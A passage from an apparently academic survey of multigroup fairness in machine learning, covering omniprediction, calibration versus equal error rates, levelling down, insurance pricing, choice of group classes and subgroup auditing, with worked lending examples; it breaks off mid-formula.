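The backwards renter scores fail this test, because the overestimates carry more weight than the underestimates.

Multi-group learning does not ensure calibration either. If the lender replaced its scores of 0.9 and 0.4 with 0.99 and 0.01, it would make the same decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. But another lender, for whom a default costs a third as much as a lost customer, should approve anyone whose chance of repayment is above 0.25. This lender would approve everyone if it had the true scores, but would wrongly refuse everyone scored 0.01 if it had the distorted ones.

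Omniprediction is the guarantee that a single predictor serves users with different costs. For every loss ℓ in a chosen family, it requires

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, h(x))] + ε, where the minimum is over all h in H.

Here k(p) is the action with the lowest expected loss when the chance of the outcome is p. A user can choose this action from the score and their own loss function, without retraining the model. Multicalibration with respect to H guarantees omniprediction for a wide range of losses, including squared error.

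Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues proved in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (October 2026) that the converse fails. An omnipredictor can be wrong on average even for the whole population. Suppose that half of all cases have the outcome, in a pattern that no model in H can detect even partly. Scoring everyone 0.5 then satisfies omniprediction, because no rival does better. If the score is raised to 1 for exactly those cases that have the outcome, the guarantee still holds, because every changed score has moved towards the truth. But the average score is now 0.75, while only half of the cases have the outcome. A developer who wants fair treatment of groups therefore has to require it separately. Casacuberta and colleagues also show that a stronger version of omniprediction, in which the predictor's own estimate of its advantage over each rival must be about right, does imply a form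 of calibration and multiaccuracy.

Basic omniprediction covers only the population as a whole. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends it to every group in a class. In the paper's hospital example, an intensive care doctor wants few wrong decisions about one set of patients, while an actuary wants precise probabilities for another. A single predictor can serve both, and the number of training cases it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and rivals. The allowance for small groups is also tighter, at ε/√μ instead of the ε/μ described earlier. With ε = 0.01, the allowance for the young self-employed applicants is about four percentage points instead of almost 17. The developer still has to choose the losses, groups and rivals in advance.

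### The conflict between calibration and equal error rates

The lender's scores are calibrated for both groups, but homeowners score higher on average than renters with the same outcome. Among people who repay, the average score is 0.85 for homeowners and 0.70 for renters. Among those who default, it is 0.60 for homeowners and 0.45 for renters.

No calibrated scores can close both gaps unless they predict perfectly. Let b be a group's base rate, the share of its members with the outcome. Let m₁ be the average score of members with the outcome and m₀ the average score of those without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

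b m₁ + (1 − b) m₀ = b.

If two groups have the same m₁ and m₀ but different base rates, this equation must hold for two values of b. Each side is a straight line in b, and two lines that meet at two points are the same line. That requires m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction.

A similar conflict arises with decisions. Suppose that 80 of 100 homeowners and 60 of 100 renters would repay a loan. In both groups, the lender refuses 10% of those who would repay, and 90% of the applicants it approves repay. It therefore approves 72 homeowners who repay and eight who default, and 54 renters who repay and six who default. The false positive rate is 40% for homeowners (eight of 20 defaulters) but 15% for renters (six of 40).

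Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that differences in error rates between groups need not be a sign of discrimination, though they accept that equal error rates are the better goal in some contexts. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that the forecast was too pessimistic about its two dry days, but nobody could have told those days apart from the wet ones in advance. The argument is weaker for people than for weather, because a refused loan applicant may have good evidence of reliability that the lender never asked for.

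### When one group is harder to predict

Suppose the lowest error that any model can reach with the available inputs is 5% for salaried applicants and 20% for self-employed ones. Multi-group learning leaves this gap. Equal error rates would have to be at least 20%, because no model does better for the self-employed. With 1,000 applicants in each group, equalizing at 20% would add 150 mistakes among the salaried and prevent none among the self-employed. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else.

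Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down, which makes groups more equal by harming one without helping another, can rarely be justified. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The developer can first reclassify some uncertain black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. When further changes would reduce accuracy too much, the developer can still close the remaining gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. That step leaves more cancers undetected and helps no black patient.

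Developers can make the better-off group worse off without intending to, because the most accurate way to close a gap is to change the least certain predictions in both groups. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. They acknowledge that such a fall does not prove the harm was avoidable. Developers also tend to report only the size of the gap, which hides any group's losses.

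Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce differences in which groups see certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that the system reduced the differences the settlement measured but also raised advertisers' costs, so the ads for opportunities reached fewer people.

Some egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so levelling down improves matters in at least one respect. Most also care about welfare, so they can still reject levelling down overall. A more practical reply is that the 20% error is only the lowest possible with the data and features the developer has. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention training data drawn mostly from white patients, poorer health records for black patients, and pulse oximeters that overestimate blood oxygen in minority patients. A duty to equalise errors gives the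 developer a reason to fix such problems, whereas a model that already does as well as its inputs allow meets the groupwise guarantee without further work.

Better inputs can close a gap without harming anyone. Suppose rent payment histories single out 25 of the 60 renters scored 0.4, and 20 of those 25 would repay. Approving the 25 cuts the renters' errors from 28 to 13, below the homeowners' 16, and no homeowner loses a loan. Multicalibration would not have prompted this change, because the old scores were already calibrated for every group that could be defined from the old form.

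But an equality rule alone does not require the developer to collect the histories, since making worse decisions for homeowners would also satisfy it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses preventing this levelling down by combining equality with a baseline for each group. Under such a rule, the model with errors of 5% and 20% would stay unchanged until better inputs became available. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as a minimum share of cancers that the system must detect in every group. They still recommend measuring gaps between groups as a warning sign. That seems the right use of equality here, because a large gap is a good reason to look for missing information but not to make accurate predictions worse.

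### Insurance prices and loan decisions

An insurer charges customers according to its predictions, so multicalibration applies directly to the price. In *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) call a premium multicalibrated if, in every group, the customers who pay any given amount cost the insurer that amount on average. Groups that pay the same price then don't subsidise each other. They prove that correcting a premium to meet this condition, using the true average costs, never raises its expected loss under squared error and related measures.

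One test of the idea used 677,991 French motor insurance policies, with vehicle age standing in for a sensitive attribute. The original model's premiums were too low for the riskiest policies. Calibrating the model overall reduced its deviance, a measure of prediction error, from 36,311 to 33,883 on test data. Calibrating it within three vehicle-age groups reduced deviance further, to 33,780, so most of the gain came from overall calibration. Calibrating within groups also lowered the Gini coefficient, which measures how well the premiums separate high risks from low ones, from 0.72 to 0.69.

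Multicalibration can conflict with the law. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to charge otherwise similar men and women the same premium. If men who pay €500 cost the insurer €550 on average and women who pay €500 cost it €450, only a premium that depends on sex can be calibrated for both. Denuit and colleagues therefore recommend multicalibration for attributes that insurers may legally use but might have to defend using, such as disability.

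When a lender turns calibrated scores into approvals and refusals, it can lose the equality between groups that calibration provides. Suppose most approved applicants in one group have scores near 0.95, and most in another have scores just above the cut-off. The approved applicants in the two groups then repay at different rates, even if every score is correct. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, measured this effect in FICO credit score data. With the most accurate decisions, 91% of approved white applicants and 79% of approved black applicants repaid. Among those refused, 20% of white and 13% of black applicants would have repaid.

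Their algorithm finds the most accurate decisions for which both percentages are the same in every group. On the FICO data, 91% of approved applicants in each group then repay, and 23% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, which is higher than before for both groups. Accuracy falls from 88.2% to 86.8%. Since the overall repayment rate of black applicants does not change, we can infer from these figures that their approval rate falls by roughly 15 percentage points. A lender who wanted to widen access to credit would therefore do better with the original decisions.

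Equalising these percentages also becomes harder with more groups, because the same pair of values must be achievable in every group. Benger and Ligett expect exact solutions to become rarer as the number of groups grows, and suggest minimising the differences instead. Calibration doesn't have this problem, because scores equal to the true chances are calibrated for every group at once.

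## Deciding which groups the guarantee should cover

A developer with limited data can only approximate the true chances, and can check the approximation for only some groups. Someone therefore has to choose the group class G, the collection of groups for which the model must meet the guarantee. G can range from a list of two or three groups to a collection that anyone may add to after the model is in use.

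### From a written list to groups named later

| Groups covered | What the developer fixes in advance | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| A written list | Every group | Nothing |
| All combinations of chosen attributes | The attributes and their categories | Which combinations the model serves badly |
| All groups definable from chosen features | The features and the form of the rules | The weights and cut-offs that define a group |
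| Every large group that a simple rule can pick out | The inputs, a limit on complexity and a minimum size | Which inputs matter |
| Groups named later by anyone | The inputs, the loss and a test for proposals | The group class itself |

Constrained training usually starts from a written list of protected groups. A developer who covers combinations of attributes instead does not have to list each group. Kearns and colleagues mention a Facebook hate speech policy that named attributes such as race, sex and religious affiliation and protected any group defined by a combination of them, so black women counted as a protected group in their own right.

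Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full intersections, which are groups that specify every attribute. If a group can also leave attributes unspecified, as "women under thirty" leaves eight, each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, including the whole population. Each applicant belongs to 1,024 of these 59,049 groups.

Checking only full intersections can miss a disparity that affects a broader group. In an example from Kim and colleagues, adapted here to sex and age, a model approves 90% of younger men and of older men but only 10% of younger women and of older women. The four intersections are equally large, and each is 40 points from the overall rate of 50%. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the population gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for each intersection, but 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for women as a whole. A developer who checks only the intersections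 and tolerates a weighted gap of 0.1 would miss the disparity for women.

Rules over features can define more groups than combinations can. In the linear rules of Kearns and colleagues, each of the 18 protected features adds or subtracts points, and a group is everyone above some total. There are infinitely many such groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't distinguish protected features from others, so their class of large, simply defined groups can use any input. MCGrad, the method from Meta's engineers, also starts from features rather than a list of groups. A lender using such a class would cover self-employed applicants with several small debts even if nobody had thought of them as a group.

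Researchers often say that none of these methods need the groups to be fixed before training, which can mean two things. With combinations, features or simple rules, the developer fixes the class of groups in advance but does not need to know which of them the model will fail. Groups outside the class have no guarantee. Only the bias bounty framework of Globus-Harris and colleagues leaves the class open, though a proposed group must still be a rule that the model can apply to its inputs. For example, nobody can add carers as a group if the application form does not ask whether applicants care for a sick relative.

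### Why the class needs a limit

If G contained every possible set of applicants, one of its groups would be the 100 applicants the lender misjudged in the past. The error rate in that group is 100%, and no imperfect model could pass. Kearns and colleagues criticise Zhang and Neill's earlier auditing method for searching all possible subgroups, which risked reporting chance patterns as unfairness.

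A finite list of groups avoids the problem, and an infinite class can too if its rules are simple enough. The usual measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of people that the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way.

The rules "income above t", with any cut-off t, have a VC dimension of 1. They can include or exclude any one person, but no cut-off includes the poorer of two people and leaves out the richer. If 1,000 applicants all have different incomes, these rules can divide them in only 1,001 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways. They could single out the lender's 100 errors only if those errors fell on the 100 highest earners. Linear rules over 18 features have a VC dimension of 19, which is still small.

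Kearns and colleagues prove that, when the dimension is bounded, the unfairness measured in a large enough sample is close to the true unfairness for every group in the class at once. The number of cases needed grows roughly as

(VC(H) + VC(G)) / ε²,

where ε is the acceptable error in the group's gap multiplied by its weight. The model class H appears because training searches over models as well as groups, and a flexible model can look fair by chance. Groups that people name later come from no bounded class, so protection against chance findings has to come from fresh data.

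### How many people a group needs

For a finite class the calculation is short. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, states that the measured error rate in a random sample of n group members differs from the true rate by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). With M groups, the chance that at least one measurement is that far off is at most M times as large. Setting 2M exp(−2nt²) to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin that holds for all M groups together with 95% confidence:

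t = √( ln(2M / 0.05) / 2n ).

| People in the group | Checking 1 group | Checking 1,024 groups | Checking 59,049 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 23.0 points | 27.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.3 points | 8.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 2.7 points |

The bound is conservative because it holds for any error rate and ignores the overlap between groups. Even under this bound, the number of groups matters far less than their size. Checking 59,049 groups instead of one only doubles the margin. With twenty attributes and 3.5 billion groups, the margin for a group of 100 rises from 27 points to 36.

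In real data, intersections of protected attributes are often tiny. Kim and colleagues reduce each of the 18 protected attributes in the Communities and Crime data to yes or no, which allows 262,144 combinations. Only 1,180 of these occur among the 1,994 communities, and all but five contain 1% of the sample or less. Some fairness measures depend entirely on such groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that comparing the best-served subgroup with the worst-served one requires an estimate for every subgroup, however sparse its data.

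### Allowances for small groups

Developers usually deal with small groups in one of two ways. They set a minimum size and promise nothing to groups below it, or they use the 1/μ tolerance described earlier, which loosens as a group's share of the population shrinks. The second approach is convenient because multiplying the tolerance by μ gives a single limit on how much any group's gap contributes to the total. But it also implicitly sets a minimum size, since with ε = 0.01 it allows any error rate for a group below 1% of the population.

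The 1/μ tolerance is much looser than sampling error requires. Suppose the lender has a million past cases. It can measure the error rate of a group with 1% of them, 10,000 people, to within 2.7 percentage points, even when it checks all 59,049 groups. But with ε = 0.01, the tolerance for that group is 100 points. If the lender cut ε to 0.0027, the sampling margin for all million cases, the tolerance would still be 27 points. Sampling error grows only as 1/√μ as groups get smaller, and Balakrishnan and colleagues achieve this scaling in panprediction.

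A tolerance that loosens as groups shrink also faces a moral objection. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a requirement called minimal justice, which says that the standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups than for others. The tolerance violates this requirement whenever the small groups are also the disadvantaged ones, as they often are. In the Adult income data, according to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, 37% of non-white people share their exact combination of recorded attributes with at most 24 others, compared with 9% of white people.

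Himmelreich and colleagues add that the tolerance gives developers a reason not to collect more data on a minority. Suppose a model is right about 15% of a minority and 85% of people overall. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, and the model passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more records until the minority makes up 20%, and the accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the model fails.

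*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) ties the allowance to the uncertainty. It counts only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. If a group's gap is 12 points and the confidence interval runs from 3 to 21, the measure is 3 points; if the interval runs from −5 to 29, it is zero. The accompanying training method penalises gaps mainly where the evidence for them is strong. For intersectional groups with few records, it achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the methods it was compared with, and preserved accuracy where no disparity was statistically clear. With this measure, more data on a badly served group makes the disparity easier to detect without changing the standard. But the method still does little for a small group with a real disparity and few records.

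### Training on sparse intersections

The doubly-regressing method, which Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, constrains all groups defined by one or two attributes, but constrains intersections of three or more attributes only if they meet a minimum size. It is meant to make the whole distribution of scores, not just the selection rate, the same inside and outside each of these groups.

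To test all the selected groups together, the method assigns each person +1 or −1 for membership in each group. An auxiliary model then predicts a weighted combination of these values from the main model's scores alone. If its predictions match, the scores differ between groups. Training adjusts the auxiliary model and the weights to improve the match, while adjusting the main model to weaken the match and keep its scores accurate. Because one group can receive all the weight, the best match is at least as large as the gap for any single group, so reducing it limits the worst gap.

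In a timing test, increasing the number of subgroups from 16 to 16,384 lengthened the running time by only 27%. On the Adult and Dutch census data, the method did about as well as simpler ones. It did better on Communities and Crime, where it was fairer than a penalty on single attributes by both measures, and fairer on single attributes than a version of Kearns and colleagues' method. The method can substantially reduce accuracy. On the Adult data, a variant for equalised odds cut the worst weighted subgroup gap, averaged over true and false positive rates, from 0.042 to 0.003, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.4%.

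Kim and colleagues also used test data to check which groups had gained. Large groups gained consistently, and medium-sized groups gained if the minimum group size was not too high. For the smallest groups, the change was around zero or negative and varied widely whatever minimum they set, so including a tiny group in the class did not reliably protect it.

### Checking every combination

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* instead sets no minimum group size. Its classifier sorts people with identical entries into profiles and must give everyone in a profile the same yes-or-no prediction. It uses Bayesian inference with a uniform prior to calculate, from the outcomes in a profile, how many positive outcomes another sample of the same size might plausibly contain.

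If three of six people in a profile have the outcome, totals of zero and six are both plausible at the example's significance level, so either prediction is allowed. If 51 of 100 have it, neither zero nor 100 is plausible, and the classifier abstains. An optimisation program then chooses predictions for the remaining profiles so that their total is also plausible in every broader group. The 45,222 people in the Adult data form 1,376 profiles and 81,380 broader groups.

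| Dataset | Share of people on whom it abstains | Accuracy on the rest | Best of three standard models on the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| Bank Marketing (deposits) | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 9.6% | 77.6% | 68.7% |

These accuracies come from the same records that the classifier used to make its predictions, whereas the standard models trained on 80% of them. This matters most for COMPAS, where 5,388 defendants fall into 1,485 profiles, an average of fewer than four people per profile. A defendant's own outcome can strongly affect the prediction for that defendant, so the nine-point lead may not hold for new cases.

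The consistency test is also loose. To find any set of predictions that passed the test for every group in the Adult data, the significance level had to be lowered to about one in ten million. In a group of 103 non-white married women in office jobs, 34 of whom had high incomes, any number of positive predictions from 2 to 67 passes. The test still rejected a decision tree and a neural network that predicted a high income for none of these women.

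The classifier abstains mostly on large profiles. On the Adult data, the 63 profiles on which it abstains average 362 people, compared with 33 across all profiles. It also abstains on a COMPAS profile of 126 men, 45% of whom reoffended. Predicting "no" for all of them would have the lowest expected error, and a score of 0.45 would be calibrated, so the difficulty comes from requiring a yes-or-no answer that also matches the group's rate. Handing such cases to a person may still be wise.

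Even this exhaustive class of groups depends on choices made beforehand. The Adult experiment records race only as white or non-white, so none of its 81,380 broader groups is specific to black women.

### When the chosen groups make the model worse

The groups in which a developer sees a disparity may be the wrong ones to train on. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, ICML 2025) starts with a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. The model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and different proportions of men and women had them.

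They recreated this pattern in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of faces and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The clue matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in training, but did not help predict the diagnosis in the test data. They trained 306 models, using four methods of reducing bias and up to 15 ways of dividing people into groups. The main measure was AUC, which is 1 when the scores rank every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 when the ranking is random.

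Dividing people by the second attribute, which was sex in the X-ray data, lowered AUC in 10 of 16 experiments compared with no mitigation, by as much as 0.14. Dividing them by both clue and diagnosis raised AUC by more than 0.10 in the best cases, and also worked better for the groups with the visible disparity. For two methods that reweight the training data, average accuracy in the worse-served of those groups was 70.5% without mitigation, 69.4% when the methods used those groups, and 77.9% when they used clue and diagnosis. The drop to 69.4% is within the variation between runs, but the rise to 77.9% is well outside it.

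The clue matches the diagnosis in 80% to 95% of the training cases however a developer weights the two sexes, so the model keeps relying on it. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of clue and diagnosis lowers the match to 50%, which makes the clue useless. Splitting helpful groups more finely made no significant difference, while random groups generally did harm. Irrelevant groups are therefore a greater risk than too many groups for a developer who is unsure of the cause.

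Alloula and colleagues built the bias into their data, so they knew its cause, which developers rarely know. They studied only misleading clues, and they tested methods that change training rather than the multigroup corrections described later. But a wider class of groups would not have solved this problem by itself. In the training records the pacemaker does predict the diagnosis, so a model that uses it can be calibrated for both sexes, with and without pacemakers. The fault appears only in cases where the pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis.

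### Which intersections deserve protection

Sample sizes determine which groups a developer can measure, but they do not determine which groups deserve protection. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation allows 2,520 combinations, and that it is unclear where a developer should stop. But it also argues that there is no sufficient moral justification for looking only at individual attributes.

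One answer is to choose groups based on history and power. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) argues that systems of oppression act on combinations of protected attributes and affect people's ability to succeed, so a definition of fairness should protect minorities and correct the differences that oppression has produced. This gives a reason to limit which groups are covered. Black women are a group of moral concern because of racism and sexism, whereas an arbitrary group, such as left-handed people with odd house numbers, faces nothing comparable. This view also usually targets equal rates across protected groups, on the assumption that potential does not differ much between them.

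But someone must recognise the oppression before training, and the relevant groups change with place and purpose. Himmelreich and colleagues give the examples of Hungarian Roma in housing, Maghrebi French people in the labour market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. A list drawn up for one of these settings would be little use in another. The law may also restrict collecting data on group membership.

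Multigroup methods that aim for the best performance in each group can largely avoid ranking groups by moral importance, because serving one group well doesn't require serving another worse. A developer can cover left-handed people as well as black women, though this takes more data and computation. If a method instead requires equal rates across groups, each added group can reduce accuracy for others, so each needs a moral justification. Defenders of the structural view can reply that accurate predictions of unjust outcomes still pass the injustice on, and that covering more groups doesn't prevent this.

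Himmelreich and colleagues question the goal of equality and suggest sufficiency instead, meaning that the model should be good enough for everyone. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, say 70%, and tests every group against it. This leaves open who bears the burden of proof. Their "optimist" calls a model fair unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while their "pessimist" calls it unfair until the data show that every group is above it.

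For small groups, the two rules can give opposite results. A model that is right about 15 of 25 people, an accuracy of 60%, passes under the optimistic rule because the upper end of the confidence interval is 76%. A model that is right about 20 of 25, or 80%, fails under the pessimistic rule because the lower end is 67%. The pessimistic rule gives developers a reason to collect more data about small groups, and it seems the better choice where a wrong decision could take away someone's liberty or home. However, under this rule a model may fail for years because of groups it serves well.

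## Finding a group that the model serves badly

Once a developer has chosen a guarantee and a group class, an auditor has to check whether the model meets the guarantee for every group. The auditor can calculate one average per group if the list is short, but not if the class is too large to list. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, describe the US case *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five black women tried to sue on behalf of black women specifically. The court refused, and the judge was concerned about a proliferation of protected classes. An auditor who wants to cover combinations such as race and sex needs a way to search for a badly served group without checking every candidate.

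### Auditing by predicting the model's decisions

Kearns and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary prediction problem. The auditor looks for a rule in the group class G that predicts the model's decisions from the protected attributes. Knowing who belongs to a group helps with this if the group has a different selection rate, but if every group in G has the same rate, no rule in G can do better than guessing.

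Take the earlier model that approves only black men and white women, each a quarter of all applicants. Race alone predicts its decisions no better than a coin flip, and neither does sex. But the rule "approved if a black man, otherwise refused" is right about black men, black women and white men, which is 75% of applicants. When a model approves half of the population, the accuracy of such a rule is always

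1/2 + 2 × μ × (size of the gap),

where μ is the group's weight and the gap is the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. For black men this gives 1/2 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 75%. The equation also works in reverse, so any rule that predicts the decisions better than guessing picks out a group with a gap.

To audit false positive rates, the auditor does the same using only people whose true outcome is 0. Neither version requires access to the model or its other inputs. A regulator could audit a credit score without knowing what consumer data the company bought to build it.

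Learning theorists call this prediction task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the data perfectly. "Weak" means that when some rule in the class beats guessing by a given margin, the learner only has to beat guessing by some smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that an efficient method for auditing G gives an efficient method for weakly agnostically learning G, and vice versa.

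This makes auditing hard in theory, because weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, for some populations no algorithm can audit all combinations of attributes, or all linear rules, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

The equivalence holds for each population separately, so the result is more encouraging in practice. Logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks often predict well on real data, although they have no worst-case guarantee either. Whenever one of them can predict a model's decisions from the protected attributes, its predictions identify a group with a disparity. This is why Kearns and colleagues could use linear regression as the Auditor in their experiments.

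### Does well-behaved data make auditing easier?

The hard cases might depend on oddly distributed data, so Hsu and colleagues studied features that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and groups defined by linear rules. They found an efficient audit for rules whose boundary passes through the average person, so that every group contains exactly half of the population. For any fixed tolerance, the audit's running time is polynomial in the number of features.

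Among groups of the same size, the weighted gap rises linearly with how accurately the membership rule predicts the model's decisions. An auditor can therefore find the most unfair group of a given size by searching for the rule that best predicts those decisions, then repeat the search for other sizes. For example, searching from 10% to 50% of the population in 80 evenly spaced steps finds a group whose weighted gap is within 0.01 of the largest. Each search still needs an efficient learning algorithm.

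For linear rules in general, Hsu and colleagues show that no such audit exists if the cryptographic problem Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers assume. Their model adds up an applicant's features using secret weights, divides the possible totals into narrow stripes, and approves applicants in alternate stripes, with a little noise. Someone who knew the weights could find a disparity by placing a group's boundary at the edge of a stripe, but to anyone else the decisions look like coin flips. Distinguishing them from coin flips would solve Learning With Errors, so an efficient audit cannot even determine whether an unfair group exists.

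*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends this result to the groups that contain half the population. With d features, no polynomial-time audit can achieve a tolerance that shrinks even slightly faster than 1/√(log d). The earlier algorithm is still valid because its tolerance stays fixed as d grows.

These results concern small disparities. In the striped example, the unfairness shrinks as the number of features grows, and a lender's model is unlikely to produce such stripes by accident. The results still rule out a general-purpose audit guaranteed to find every disparity, however small.

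### Searching for a group and a better model together

A group may have a high error rate because it is hard to predict. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore search for a group g together with a model h that has lower error on g than the current model f. They call the pair (g, h) a certificate of suboptimality, because it proves that f could be better. A developer can then use h for members of g and keep f for everyone else. If g makes up a share μ of the population and h lowers error on g by Δ, overall error falls by μ × Δ, so the best pair has the largest product.

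Their first method finds g and h in a single step by training a classifier with three possible answers: 0, 1 or "defer", which leaves the decision to f. The loss is −1 for an answer that corrects one of f's mistakes, 1 for an answer that replaces a correct decision with a wrong one, and 0 for deferring or agreeing with f. The group g consists of the people for whom the classifier does not defer, and its answers for them are the model h.

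Suppose a lender approves applicants with low debt and refuses those with high debt. An auditor has eight past cases, including the outcomes of applicants whom the lender refused:

| Case | Work | Debt | Lender's decision | Outcome | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salaried | Low | Approve | Repays | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Salaried | Low | Approve | Repays | 0 | 1 |
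| 3 | Salaried | High | Refuse | Defaults | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Self-employed | Low | Approve | Repays | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Self-employed | High | Refuse | Repays | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | Self-employed | High | Refuse | Repays | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | Self-employed | High | Refuse | Repays | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | Self-employed | High | Refuse | Defaults | 1 | 0 |

The classifier's only inputs are work and debt, so it must give cases 5 to 8 the same answer. Approving all four has a total cost of −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2. No option for the other cases has a negative cost, so the minimum-cost classifier approves self-employed applicants with high debt and defers on everyone else. This group has weight 4/8. The lender was wrong about three of its four members and the new model is wrong about one, so Δ is 0.5 and μ × Δ is 0.25. The overall error rate falls from 3/8 to 1/8, which is also a drop of 0.25.

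Approving case 4 as well gives the same total of −2, because an answer that agrees with the lender adds nothing. The method could therefore report all self-employed applicants as the group, although the lender already treats those with low debt correctly. If the classifier could also use each applicant's name, it would overfit by approving only cases 5, 6 and 7, for a total of −3.

For larger datasets, Globus-Harris and colleagues train one decision tree to predict the loss from answering 0 and another to predict the loss from answering 1. The classifier gives the answer with the lower predicted loss, or defers if both predicted losses are above zero. They ran this search on an income-prediction task using US census data from thirteen states, updating the model after each pair it found. The search usually stopped after two to five rounds. The groups it found were not simple or easy to interpret,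 since each depended on two trees up to seven questions deep.

Their second method suits an auditor who wants to choose the kinds of groups and models in advance. It starts with any group and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the group fixed and train the best model h on its members.
2. Keep h fixed, collect the cases where h and f disagree, and train a group rule to pick out those where h is right.

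Each step is an ordinary classification problem. The process stops when a round improves μ × Δ by less than a chosen amount ε, which takes at most 2/ε rounds.

In the eight-case example, suppose the search starts from self-employed applicants, and h can approve everyone, refuse everyone or copy the lender's debt rule. Approving everyone makes only one mistake among the five self-employed applicants, so the search chooses it as h. This h disagrees with the lender on cases 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and is right about 5, 6 and 7. No rule based on work and debt does better than one that includes cases 5 to 8 and leaves out 3, so the search finds the same improvement of 0.25.

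If the search starts from salaried applicants instead, the best model for them is the lender's own rule. The two make the same predictions, so the search has nothing to learn from and ends without finding a group. The method guarantees only that changing g alone or h alone would not help much, so an auditor should run it from several starting points.

### The size of an error and the strength of the evidence

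When a model outputs scores, an auditor looks for miscalibration instead of wrong decisions. The most common measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, the auditor sorts people into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share who have the outcome, and averages the differences.

The result depends heavily on the width of the bins. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants at 0.61, of whom 70 repay, and another 100 at 0.69, of whom 60 repay. In a bin that runs from 0.6 to 0.7, the average score is 0.65 and 65% repay, so the measured error is zero. With bins half as wide, the two sets of applicants fall in separate bins, and the error in each is nine percentage points. But narrow bins can also show error where there is none, because each contains fewer people. If ten people in a bin each have a correct score of 0.5, the share who have the outcome will still differ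 from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average, purely by chance.

These faults can also make auditors prefer the wrong model. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, show that expected calibration error with fixed bins can rank a worse set of probabilities above a better one. They recommend choosing models by log loss or the Brier score, which measure how far each prediction is from the outcome.

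In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) avoid bins by using the Kuiper statistic. They sort people by score and keep a running total of outcome minus score. The statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest points of this total, divided by the number of people. In the lender's case, the total rises by nine across the applicants with a score of 0.61 and falls back to zero across those with a score of 0.69. The statistic is therefore at least 9/200, or 0.045, although the wide bin shows no error.

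As with error rates, a large calibration error in a small group may be due to chance. Nine extra repayments among the 100 applicants scored 0.61 is less than two standard deviations above the expected number. The same nine-percentage-point error among 10,000 applicants would be more than eighteen standard deviations above it.

To take this into account, Guy and colleagues divide each group's Kuiper statistic D by its noise level σ, the standard deviation that the final total would have if the scores were perfectly calibrated. They then take the largest ratio and convert it to the scale of the whole population:

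M = max over all groups k of Dₖ × σ₀/σₖ,

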